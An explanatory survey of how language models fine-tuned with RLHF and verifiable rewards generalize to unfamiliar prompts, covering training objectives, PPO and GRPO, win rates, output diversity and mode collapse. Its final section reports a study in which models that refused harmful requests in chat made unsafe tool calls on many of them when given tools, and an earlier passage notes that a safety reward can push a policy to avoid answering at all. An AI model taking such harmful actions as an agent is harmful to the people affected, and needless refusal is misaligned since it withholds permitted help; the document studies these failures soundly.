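# How well language models trained with RLHF and verifiable rewards generalize to unfamiliar prompts

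## What is trained, and what counts as an unfamiliar prompt

A large language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, after which it can continue a document but cannot reliably answer questions or follow instructions. They then fine-tune it by further adjusting its parameters on a much smaller set of prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it generates its own responses, and a second model, called a reward model and trained on human comparisons, scores them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works the same way, except that a program checks the answer. "Base model" means the model before whichever fine-tuning is under study.

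Training prompts are a small sample of what people will later type, so much of the value of fine-tuning depends on how well the model handles prompts outside that sample. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) noted in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that almost all earlier work on RLHF had tested models on the same distribution of inputs used for fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game among their tests and concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to memorize training data while reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) worked partly with the same card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and attributed much of SFT's apparent failure to training instructions that never varied. How far the two papers contradict each other depends on what each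 method optimizes and what the test changes.

### One prompt, one response, one reward

Training is usually formalized as a reinforcement learning problem with one step per episode. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a "bandit environment" in which a random customer prompt arrives, the model responds, and the episode ends after a reward. A prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ produces a response $y$, and a reward function returns a number $r(x,y)$. The policy is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Its responses do not affect which prompt comes next. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the terms of contextual bandits, with prompts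 as states and whole responses as actions.

Some experiments do not use one-step episodes. Chu and colleagues let the policy revise its answer over several steps. After each attempt, a verifier returns a reward and some text, the text and the earlier attempts go into the next prompt, and the model tries again. The one-step version is still the right place to start because the methods differ most clearly in it.

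SFT needs a dataset $D$ of prompts paired with reference responses $y^*$, and minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right].$$

The loss falls when the policy puts more probability on the reference response $y^*$ itself. In the card game, for example, a prompt may ask the policy to make 24 from 2, 2, J and K, using each card once and counting J, Q and K as 10. If the reference response is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2, the answer 2 + 10 + 2 + 10 is equally correct, but its correctness does not lower the loss.

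Reinforcement learning replaces the reference response with a score. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states the common objective cleanly:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from which the run started. This divergence is the average of $\log\,[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the policy comes to favor responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta\geq 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

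### Where the reward comes from

RLHF and RLVR can share this objective and differ only in $r$. For InstructGPT, human labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The reward model learned from every pair in the ranking by minimizing the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A reward difference of 1 thus corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. The rankings are noisy, since the training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time.

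*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for fine-tuning, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) and replaced the reward model with a verification function. The function returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. For prompts that constrain the form of the response, a small program checks whether the response complies. This leaves little room to dispute the reward, but it covers only what a program can test. A derivation that is sound until an error in the last line makes the answer wrong gets 0, the same score as a nonsensical response.

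The KL penalty matters most where the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the case of a reward for safety: the policy that maximizes it tends to avoid answering at all. Without a penalty the best policy is also deterministic, since it can always give the single top-scoring response. With one, the best policy spreads its probability, and solving the objective shows how:

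$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that depends on its reward. The final 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* used $\beta=0.05$, so the factor is $e^{200}$ for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Wrong answers therefore have almost no probability at the optimum, while correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, so this is not a prediction about the diversity of a trained model's responses.

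Some reinforcement learning methods omit the penalty, including the one Lin and colleagues use and DAPO, a widely used RLVR recipe. A policy trained without the penalty can still stay close to the starting model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after RLVR, on responses to competition mathematics questions. The distribution hardly changed at most token positions, even under DAPO, though DAPO's changes were broader than those of a second recipe, SimpleRL.

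### How PPO and GRPO use the reward

Both algorithms that recur in these experiments work in rounds. In each round, a frozen copy of the current policy generates sampled responses, called rollouts. The algorithm gives each token an advantage, a number for how much better than expected the rollout turned out. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how far each round pushes a token's probability. For example, with a clip of 0.2, a token that starts the round at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push from a positive advantage once it reaches 0.12.

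They differ in where "expected" comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value function to predict the reward, typically a network about as large as the policy, and usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

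$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt. Standard GRPO puts the KL term directly in the loss. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO computes the advantage only by comparing samples within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

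The choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of reward, so PPO need not go with RLHF, or GRPO with RLVR. *Tulu 3* used PPO for RLVR, and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model on mathematics.

### Where the responses come from

SFT uses responses that exist before training starts, while in reinforcement learning the policy generates them during training, so they change as it changes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two updates are close in form, because the SFT gradient can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning gradient. The reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ when the sampled response exactly matches the reference and zero otherwise. A reference response with a probability of 0.001 under the policy therefore has a weight of 1,000. This weighting pushes the model strongly toward text it would rarely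 have generated, which can teach it something new but can also disrupt what it had already learned.

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples, so the starting model matters. The relevant property is coverage, which *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes as the reference policy's ability to generate diverse responses across a wide range of prompts.

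SFT and reinforcement learning can train on the same prompts but different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that in a typical setup SFT gets one correct response per prompt while reinforcement learning generates eight, so reinforcement learning trains on eight times as many responses. The sources of SFT responses also vary widely between studies. Human labelers wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT. Hou and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model or from a policy already tuned with reinforcement learning, and for one puzzle Lin and colleagues used a search algorithm that supplied only moves, without reasoning.

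The studies also differ in the model they start from. Kirk and colleagues, Chu and colleagues and the InstructGPT team all began reinforcement learning from an SFT model. Their experiments compare SFT with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so a finding that "RL generalizes" applies to the two stages together. Hou and colleagues instead applied each method directly to the base model.

### What makes a prompt unfamiliar

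An in-distribution (ID) prompt comes from the same source as the training prompts but was not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt comes from a source that differs in some stated way. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, 2026) separates what changes from what an experimenter then observes. That distinction is useful here because a shift may lower scores, but a drop in score is not part of its definition. The experiments use five kinds of change, listed here in rough order of distance from training. The example prompts are modeled on the real ones.

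| What changes | Prompt in training | Prompt at test |
|---|---|---|
| A new instance | Make 24 from 2, 2, J, K. J, Q and K count as 10. | Make 24 from 3, 3, 8, Q. J, Q and K count as 10. |
| A reworded instruction | Push the box to the target. Answer up, down, left or right. | Push the box to the target. Answer 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left, 4 for right. |
| A changed rule | Make 24 from 2, 2, J, K. J, Q and K count as 10. | Make 24 from 2, 2, J, K. J counts as 11, Q as 12, K as 13. |
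| Greater difficulty | Make 24 from four cards. | Make 24 from five cards: 2, 3, 4, 5, J. |
| A new domain | Summarize this Reddit post. | Summarize this news article. |

The first row is in-distribution by definition and is the mildest real test of generalization, but it still requires a careful split between training and test data. The InstructGPT team split its data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. Otherwise, small variations on one person's request could easily have ended up in both.

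In the third row, the old answer, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2, is now wrong, and 11 + 13 + 2 − 2 is right. A policy that ignores the sentence about face cards will fail even if its arithmetic is correct. The rule change alters the distribution of prompts but not the reward function, because the checker applies whatever rule the prompt states. A rule change can therefore also test whether the policy still follows the instructions in its prompt.

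The boundaries are contestable, and the papers draw them in different places. Chu and colleagues treat the face-card test as a change of rule. Lin and colleagues classify new face-card values as instruction variations, but they count the 11, 12, 13 version as a mixed case because it also makes the problem harder by introducing numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. This distinction is reasonable, since setting all three face cards to 5 or 7 in their setup changes only the instruction. Chu and colleagues' navigation task also changes more than names. Training uses compass directions, while the test uses "left" and "right", which depend on the way the traveler is facing.

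"New domain" is even less precise. For Hou and colleagues, it means training on mathematics and testing on twelve other tasks, including science questions and action planning. In *DeepSeekMath*, it means every benchmark other than GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems), so it includes school mathematics in Chinese, on which accuracy rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent. Those tests were unfamiliar only relative to the reinforcement learning stage, because the earlier SFT stage had used a wider range of questions. All five rows also describe distance only from the fine-tuning prompts, so a test question may still have appeared in the base model's training text (contamination).

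### Performance, gap and retention

The generalization gap is a policy's score on an in-distribution (ID) test minus its score on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. A small gap doesn't imply good performance on either test, since a policy that scores 5 on both has a gap of zero. Comparing policies by their gaps can also favor the worse one. If policy A scores 80 on the ID test and 60 on the OOD test, and policy B scores 55 and 45, B has the smaller gap (10 versus 20) although A scores higher on both tests.

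On summarization, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles, and that the gap between the two tests was fairly similar for both methods. RLHF therefore did better on the unfamiliar prompts, but its performance did not drop less than SFT's. The gap also includes differences that have nothing to do with training. Kirk and colleagues scored each summary by whether GPT-4, used in place of a human judge, preferred it to a reference summary. The references for Reddit posts and news articles come from different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect better references in one of them. Comparing the gaps of two policies on the same pair of tests removes part of this problem, though a policy that already scores near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall.

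Measuring retention requires a third measurement, the starting model's score, because an OOD score alone cannot distinguish a skill that failed to transfer from one that training destroyed. If A and B both started from a model that scored 40 on the ID test and 62 on the OOD test, then A gained 40 points on the ID test and lost 2 on the OOD test, while B lost 17 on the OOD test. A is still better than B on both tests, but the user would have done slightly better on the OOD prompts with no fine-tuning.

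Retention usually means keeping abilities that fine-tuning did not target. The InstructGPT team found that reinforcement learning had made its models worse on public language benchmarks, and experimented with adding a term to the objective that rewarded predicting ordinary pretraining text. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, which had training prompts in the RLVR data. On a set of safety tests, which had none, the score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. In most of the experiments that lowered $\beta$, the policy moved further from its starting model and the average score fell.

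All of these scores can also change with the number of attempts a policy gets. Most of the comparisons allow one response per prompt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, and it can reverse the ranking of two policies.

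## Experiments with policies trained on human preferences

By 2023 RLHF was standard in the best-known chatbots, but researchers did not know which stage of training helped those models handle unfamiliar prompts. An earlier team had trained summarizers on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, but had not examined how each stage affected the result. Kirk and colleagues compared the stages on two tasks and measured how each affected output diversity. Their main experiments start from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model Meta released in 2023, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest. The pattern in the scores matters more, and it is more complicated than the usual summary that RLHF generalizes better than SFT.

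### Three policies from one base model

For summarization, the team trained an SFT policy on roughly 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which a paid annotator picked the better of two summaries. They then ran PPO against this reward model, starting from the SFT policy and using a KL coefficient of 0.05. They froze the first 80 percent of the network's layers throughout to save computation. They chose learning rates using only in-distribution data, because a developer cannot tune a model on prompts that users have not yet written.

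The third policy, best-of-16, needs no further training. The SFT policy samples sixteen summaries of a post, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This is a useful control because RLHF uses a reward model and also changes the SFT policy's parameters, while best-of-16 uses the same reward model without changing them. If an effect of RLHF also appears in best-of-16, the reward model may be enough to produce it.

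For instruction following, the team used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback that also builds on LLaMA 7B. The demonstrations for AlpacaFarm's SFT model came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and people compared the SFT model's outputs to produce the preference data.

For summarization, the ID test used held-out Reddit posts and the OOD test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, the ID test used new prompts generated by the same procedure as the training prompts, and the two OOD tests used AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. AlpacaEval draws its prompts from several public instruction and dialogue datasets. The team generated Sequential Instructions for this purpose, and each of its prompts requires several steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining the outcome and discussing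 its significance today.

### Win rates and generalization gaps

A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's output to the reference. People wrote the reference summaries, and text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers to instructions.

| Test | Policies from highest to lowest win rate | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (ID) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | |
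| News articles (OOD) | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| New prompts from the training procedure (ID) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval (OOD) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions (OOD) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF therefore beat SFT on every test, familiar or not. Its generalization gap was clearly smaller on only one of the three unfamiliar sets.

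The team also had GPT-4 compare the policies directly. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT each rose by about 3.5 percentage points from the ID prompts to AlpacaEval. Kirk and colleagues first interpret this as a sign that both methods generalize better than SFT even on the easier shift, but in their conclusion they write that RLHF generalizes about as well as SFT or slightly worse on the less difficult shifts. These statements are hard to reconcile, and a 3.5-point change is probably too small to be strong evidence for either.

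Their broader claim, that RLHF's advantage grows with the size of the shift, rests mostly on Sequential Instructions, which may not be the largest shift. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reused the instruction test sets and used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how closely the prompts resembled the SFT training prompts. AlpacaEval was less similar to the training data than Sequential Instructions, which differed more in difficulty than in wording. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles also seems like a large change, and RLHF's gap there was no smaller than SFT's. The results fit the narrower claim that RLHF helps with multi-step instructions about as well as they fit a claim about large shifts in general.

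The instruction task also limits SFT's score more than RLHF's. The SFT model learned to imitate text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 then compared its answers with text-davinci-003's, so a perfect imitator would win half the time. RLHF does not have this limit, because people can prefer answers better than any text-davinci-003 would write. This may account for some of RLHF's absolute lead on instructions, but it does not readily explain the difference in gaps, since the references come from the same model on all three sets.

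A second round of summarization experiments used OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The team split the Reddit data in three ways, training on short posts and testing on long ones, training on posts with more negative sentiment and testing on the rest, or training on a relationship-advice forum and testing on other forums. At the largest size, best-of-64 beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT on all three splits. This support is limited because the sentiment and forum splits produced almost no generalization gap for SFT, so they barely tested performance on unfamiliar prompts. The scores also came from a separate reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons, while RLHF and best-of-64 used reward models trained on parts of that set. This overlap probably favors them over SFT to some degree.

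### What a model judge can establish

The paper shows its main win rates only in bar charts. It gives numbers for a small check in which people and GPT-4 judged the same summaries. The check covered 25 posts or articles per test set, with two human labels for each summary.

| Judge | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

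On the 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference six times and the SFT summary to the reference twice, while people preferred each to the reference equally often. With so few articles, this disagreement proves little about either judge. But news is the OOD test for summarization, and the evidence that RLHF does better there in absolute terms comes from GPT-4, which the human labels neither confirm nor contradict.

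Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a good substitute for human labelers, and their case is reasonable for individual summaries. In the small check, GPT-4 agreed with people 69 to 74 percent of the time. On a larger set of existing human comparisons, it matched the human choice 71.7 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5 percent for news articles. The annotators agreed with one another at similar rates, about 70 and 66 percent.

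Whether an overall agreement rate of about 70 percent is good enough depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistently biased. Suppose a judge picks the wrong output at random a quarter of the time. Two policies with true win rates of 60 and 40 percent would then appear to score 55 and 45. The difference shrinks by half, but the order stays the same, and a large enough test set will reveal it. A consistent bias does not average out. If the judge favors a style that RLHF encourages, more prompts only make the wrong answer look more certain. The agreement rate is compatible with both kinds of error, and the check on 25 articles cannot rule out a consistent bias.

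Janiak and colleagues asked a different judge, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, to assess separate qualities of each response, and had experts label 1,920 question–response pairs by the same criteria. The judge agreed with the experts on 98.4 percent of the safety judgments, 77.6 percent of those on factuality, and 63.2 percent of those on conciseness. The researchers suspect that the win rates in earlier work mix accuracy with style and length. If so, a higher win rate on unfamiliar prompts shows that the judge prefers the answers, but not whether they are more often correct.

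### Best-of-N and the reward model

Best-of-N can be written as

$$y_{\mathrm{BoN}}=\arg\max_{i\le N} r(x,y_i),\qquad y_1,\dots,y_N\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Best-of-N sampling can fail on unfamiliar prompts if the SFT policy writes worse candidates or the reward model becomes worse at choosing among them.

Kirk and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. It gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred in 75.8 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 71.6 percent on news articles. Human annotators also agreed with one another less often about news. The reward model's accuracy exceeded their agreement rate by 5.8 points on Reddit and 5.6 points on news, so most of the drop probably comes from noisier labels. The team describes the reward model's generalization as near-perfect.

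If the reward model ranks summaries about as well on news as on Reddit, any drop in best-of-16 must come from the summaries the SFT policy writes. The win rates fit this, since best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalization gap. If the reward model had also become worse, best-of-16 would have fallen further than SFT.

Even a perfect reward model can only select from the summaries that the SFT policy writes. If the policy writes a good summary 10 percent of the time on familiar posts, 16 samples have an 81 percent chance of including at least one. If the rate drops to 2 percent on unfamiliar articles, that chance drops to 28 percent. RLHF changes the policy itself, so in principle it can make these rare good summaries common.

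The accuracy figures may not carry over to best-of-16, though, because they were measured on pairs of summaries that an earlier team had collected. Sixteen summaries from one policy may resemble one another more closely and be harder to rank. The result also covers only one task. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why, noting only that the tasks are very different and the training procedures not identical. Best-of-16 also takes a lot of compute to use, because every answer requires sixteen generations and sixteen passes through the reward model.

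### Diversity for one prompt and across prompts

A policy can lack diversity in two different ways. It may give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt, or it may give answers to different prompts that all sound alike. Kirk and colleagues measured both, using 500 prompts and sampling sixteen outputs for each. Write $O_i$ for the set of outputs to prompt $x_i$, $y_{i,1}$ for the first of them, and $D$ for any measure of how varied a set of texts is. Then

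$$\mathrm{PerInput}_D(\pi)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}D(O_i),\qquad \mathrm{AcrossInput}_D(\pi)=D\big(\{y_{1,1},y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1}\}\big).$$

The experiments used three diversity measures as $D$. The first counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of one to five consecutive tokens, and is adjusted so that short outputs do not look more varied than they are. The second is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs' Sentence-BERT embeddings. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. This measure is higher when the outputs contain more contradictions and fewer implications.

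For LLaMA 7B on summarization, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the n-gram and Sentence-BERT measures, but reduced diversity across inputs much less. On the NLI measure, which captures logical diversity, the RLHF and SFT summaries did not differ meaningfully in either case.

The OPT results, which the paper prints in full, are more extreme. These are the scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three ways of splitting the data:

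| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For the largest OPT model, the RLHF policy wrote almost the same summary sixteen times for a given post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT policy's. NLI diversity also fell sharply, so the null result for LLaMA does not extend to OPT. At the smallest size, 125 million parameters, RLHF also reduced diversity across inputs, with the Sentence-BERT score dropping from 0.73 to 0.63. Kirk and colleagues describe RLHF models as consistently less diverse on this measure, but their largest OPT model is an exception.

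It is unclear why RLHF makes outputs less diverse. For LLaMA, best-of-16 was about as diverse across inputs as SFT or more so on the first two measures, which suggests that using a reward model doesn't by itself make outputs to different prompts more alike. The loss of per-input diversity also doesn't seem to require a good reward model. In a side experiment, OPT reward models with 125 million parameters picked the preferred summary only 48.2 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, yet RLHF at that size still reduced the per-input n-gram score from 0.81 to 0.15. Optimizing hard against almost any score may be enough to make a policy's outputs less diverse, whether or not the score reflects what people like.

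The team trained summarizers with several values of the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Larger values generally lowered the win rate, as expected, but they also lowered per-input diversity. This second result is surprising because a larger $\beta$ pulls the optimal policy back toward the SFT policy, which should restore diversity. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since a policy that never leaves its starting point keeps its starting diversity, but within the range they tried, raising $\beta$ generally reduced performance without making the output more varied.

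These results all concern summarization. The team also ran initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models and saw no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures, designed for outputs of about a sentence, were the problem, and noted that RLHF models write longer answers, which distorts most of the scores. So the best-known evidence that RLHF reduces diversity comes from a task where people rarely want sixteen different answers, and the study has no usable measurement for story writing, where they might.

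### Does RLHF cause mode collapse?

This narrowing is usually called "mode collapse", and people had linked it to RLHF before anyone measured it carefully. In a widely read 2022 post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the pseudonymous writer janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 would answer "97" with high confidence when asked for a random number, and speculated about a connection to RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had not used reinforcement learning on this model, but had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, a form of SFT.

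Researchers at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, followed this up in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They measured the entropy of the next token on four prompts for a random number. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. The RLHF model did not fix on 97, and the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the others. The researchers also argued that a KL penalty limits how far entropy can fall, whereas ordinary SFT has no such limit, but they conceded that the bound might be too loose to matter. They later added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

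One commenter objected that next-token entropy doesn't capture the kind of sameness that users complain about. A model might have many equally likely ways to continue a story at every step and still end every story with a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing the embeddings of whole outputs. The Conjecture researchers had tried this with one embedding model but gave up because it placed similar completions far apart.

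The Sentence-BERT scores of Kirk and colleagues are close to what the commenter asked for. They show that outputs for a single prompt were much less diverse after RLHF than after SFT, despite the KL penalty. That counts against the Conjecture argument, at least for summaries. But the SFT model was the baseline, so any diversity that SFT had already removed would not show up in the comparison. In separate controlled experiments, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the diversity of both next-token predictions and complete outputs after each stage of fine-tuning. It found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two kinds of diversity differently, which would help explain why a test on random numbers and a test on whole summaries lead to opposite conclusions.

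The evidence that models repeat themselves on a single prompt is far stronger than the evidence for collapse across inputs, where they produce the same kind of text even for different prompts. Kirk and colleagues say they provide the first rigorous demonstration of collapse across inputs, but the effect was small for LLaMA and absent in their largest OPT model.

### Counting only usable outputs

None of these measures accounts for output quality, so random tokens would score very well on distinct n-grams. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only outputs that meet a quality standard, and calls the result effective semantic diversity.

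They developed the idea mainly on code, where a computer can check both quality and meaning. They took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the actual task, leaving only a description of the input and an empty function for the model to fill in however it liked. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs, however different their text. In its simplest form, the score for $K$ programs is

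$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{\text{number of distinct behaviors among the valid programs}}{K}.$$

For example, suppose an SFT model writes sixteen programs, of which six run and all six behave differently. It scores 6/16, or 0.38. If a preference-tuned model writes sixteen programs, of which fourteen run and show eight distinct behaviors, it scores 8/16, or 0.50, even though its valid programs repeat one another more.

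The study found that, among valid programs alone, those from preference-tuned models were less diverse. But these models produced so many more valid programs that their output was more diverse overall than that of SFT and base models. Reinforcement learning in particular was associated with less variety in wording and code structure, but not in what the programs did. Preference-tuned models had the same overall advantage on 100 creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity.

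Shypula and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than the one by Kirk and colleagues because it uses published models. In the LLaMA 2 family, the SFT and reinforcement learning models come from different developers and were trained on different data. For LLaMA 3.1, several models in the reinforcement learning group belong to the *Tulu 3* series, whose final stage uses verifiable rewards, so the group does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Running without an error is also a low standard for a program.

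To compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, the study also scores pairs, but this formula can give a set a higher score because some of its programs crash. It counts a pair with one working program and one broken program as fully different. Suppose five programs out of ten crash and the other five behave identically. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 combine a working program with a broken one, so the set scores 0.56. Ten working programs that behave identically score 0. The simpler count gives both sets 0.10, which seems closer to what a user would want. For creative writing, the study uses a different formula that multiplies the quality scores, so a pair with one worthless story gets no credit.

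Still, bad outputs can raise raw diversity scores, and they presumably account for some of the variety in the SFT policy's summaries, which GPT-4 preferred less often. They probably don't account for all of it. If sixteen summaries are nearly identical, they amount to about one summary, however good, so the SFT policy would offer more choice if at least two of its sixteen were both acceptable and different. Whether RLHF reduces useful diversity probably depends on how often the SFT model succeeds. When most SFT outputs fail, as with difficult code, a higher success rate can outweigh the repetition, but there is less to gain when most are already acceptable.

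### Comparisons with newer preference methods

PPO is now one of several common ways to train on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to favor the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and drops the reference model.

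Janiak and colleagues compared all of these with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 on LLaMA 7B. They trained on AlpacaFarm instructions and safety data, and tested on AlpacaEval, Sequential Instructions and Reddit summaries. This time, summarization was the unfamiliar task. For instructions, they counted a response as a success if the judge found it at least as good as the reference, so ties favored the policy.

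All the methods were about equally factual on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, DPO and KTO did best, and SFT generalized worst, which agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding about SFT. Unlike PPO, DPO and KTO can learn from a fixed dataset of existing responses. If they generalize at least as well as PPO, the advantage over SFT may come largely from preference data, which includes examples of what not to write, and less from reinforcement learning. The good results of best-of-16 in the earlier study are consistent with this, since it also uses human comparisons without reinforcement learning.

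The average of the three diversity measures was similar across methods, though the Sentence-BERT scores differed more. Kirk and colleagues had also seen no clear difference on instructions, so this doesn't quite count as a failure to replicate the earlier drop in diversity. Janiak and colleagues also based their NLI measure on implications alone, while the original counted contradictions too. They report that PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity, which means offering a helpful alternative when refusing a harmful request. The conciseness result depends on the judgments where their judge and the human experts agreed least.

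## Tests of whether trained conduct carries over to new situations

Win rates measure the quality of answers, but developers also fine-tune models for conduct, which means being honest, avoiding harm and staying within their instructions. The usual measure of conduct is the share of test runs in which the model does something it should not. Among changes of situation, the move from chat to agentic work has caused the most trouble. An agent is a model that can use tools by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that a program carries out, such as fetching a web page or sending a payment. Most safety training has used chat prompts, so agentic prompts are out-of-distribution for it.

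### Refusing in chat and refusing to act

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote each harmful request in matched versions, one for plain chat and two for a model with tools. They tested five open models and considered only the requests that each model had refused in chat. With tools available and ordinary wording, the same model made an unsafe tool call on between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of those requests. Command R's low figure is not very reassuring, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) cut the rate from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3.

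The matched versions differ in wording as well as in the presence of tools, since the agentic ones ask for specific tools by name. Even in chat, a model that refuses a request may comply with a reworded version, so a second chat prompt would have shown how much of the gap comes from rewording alone.

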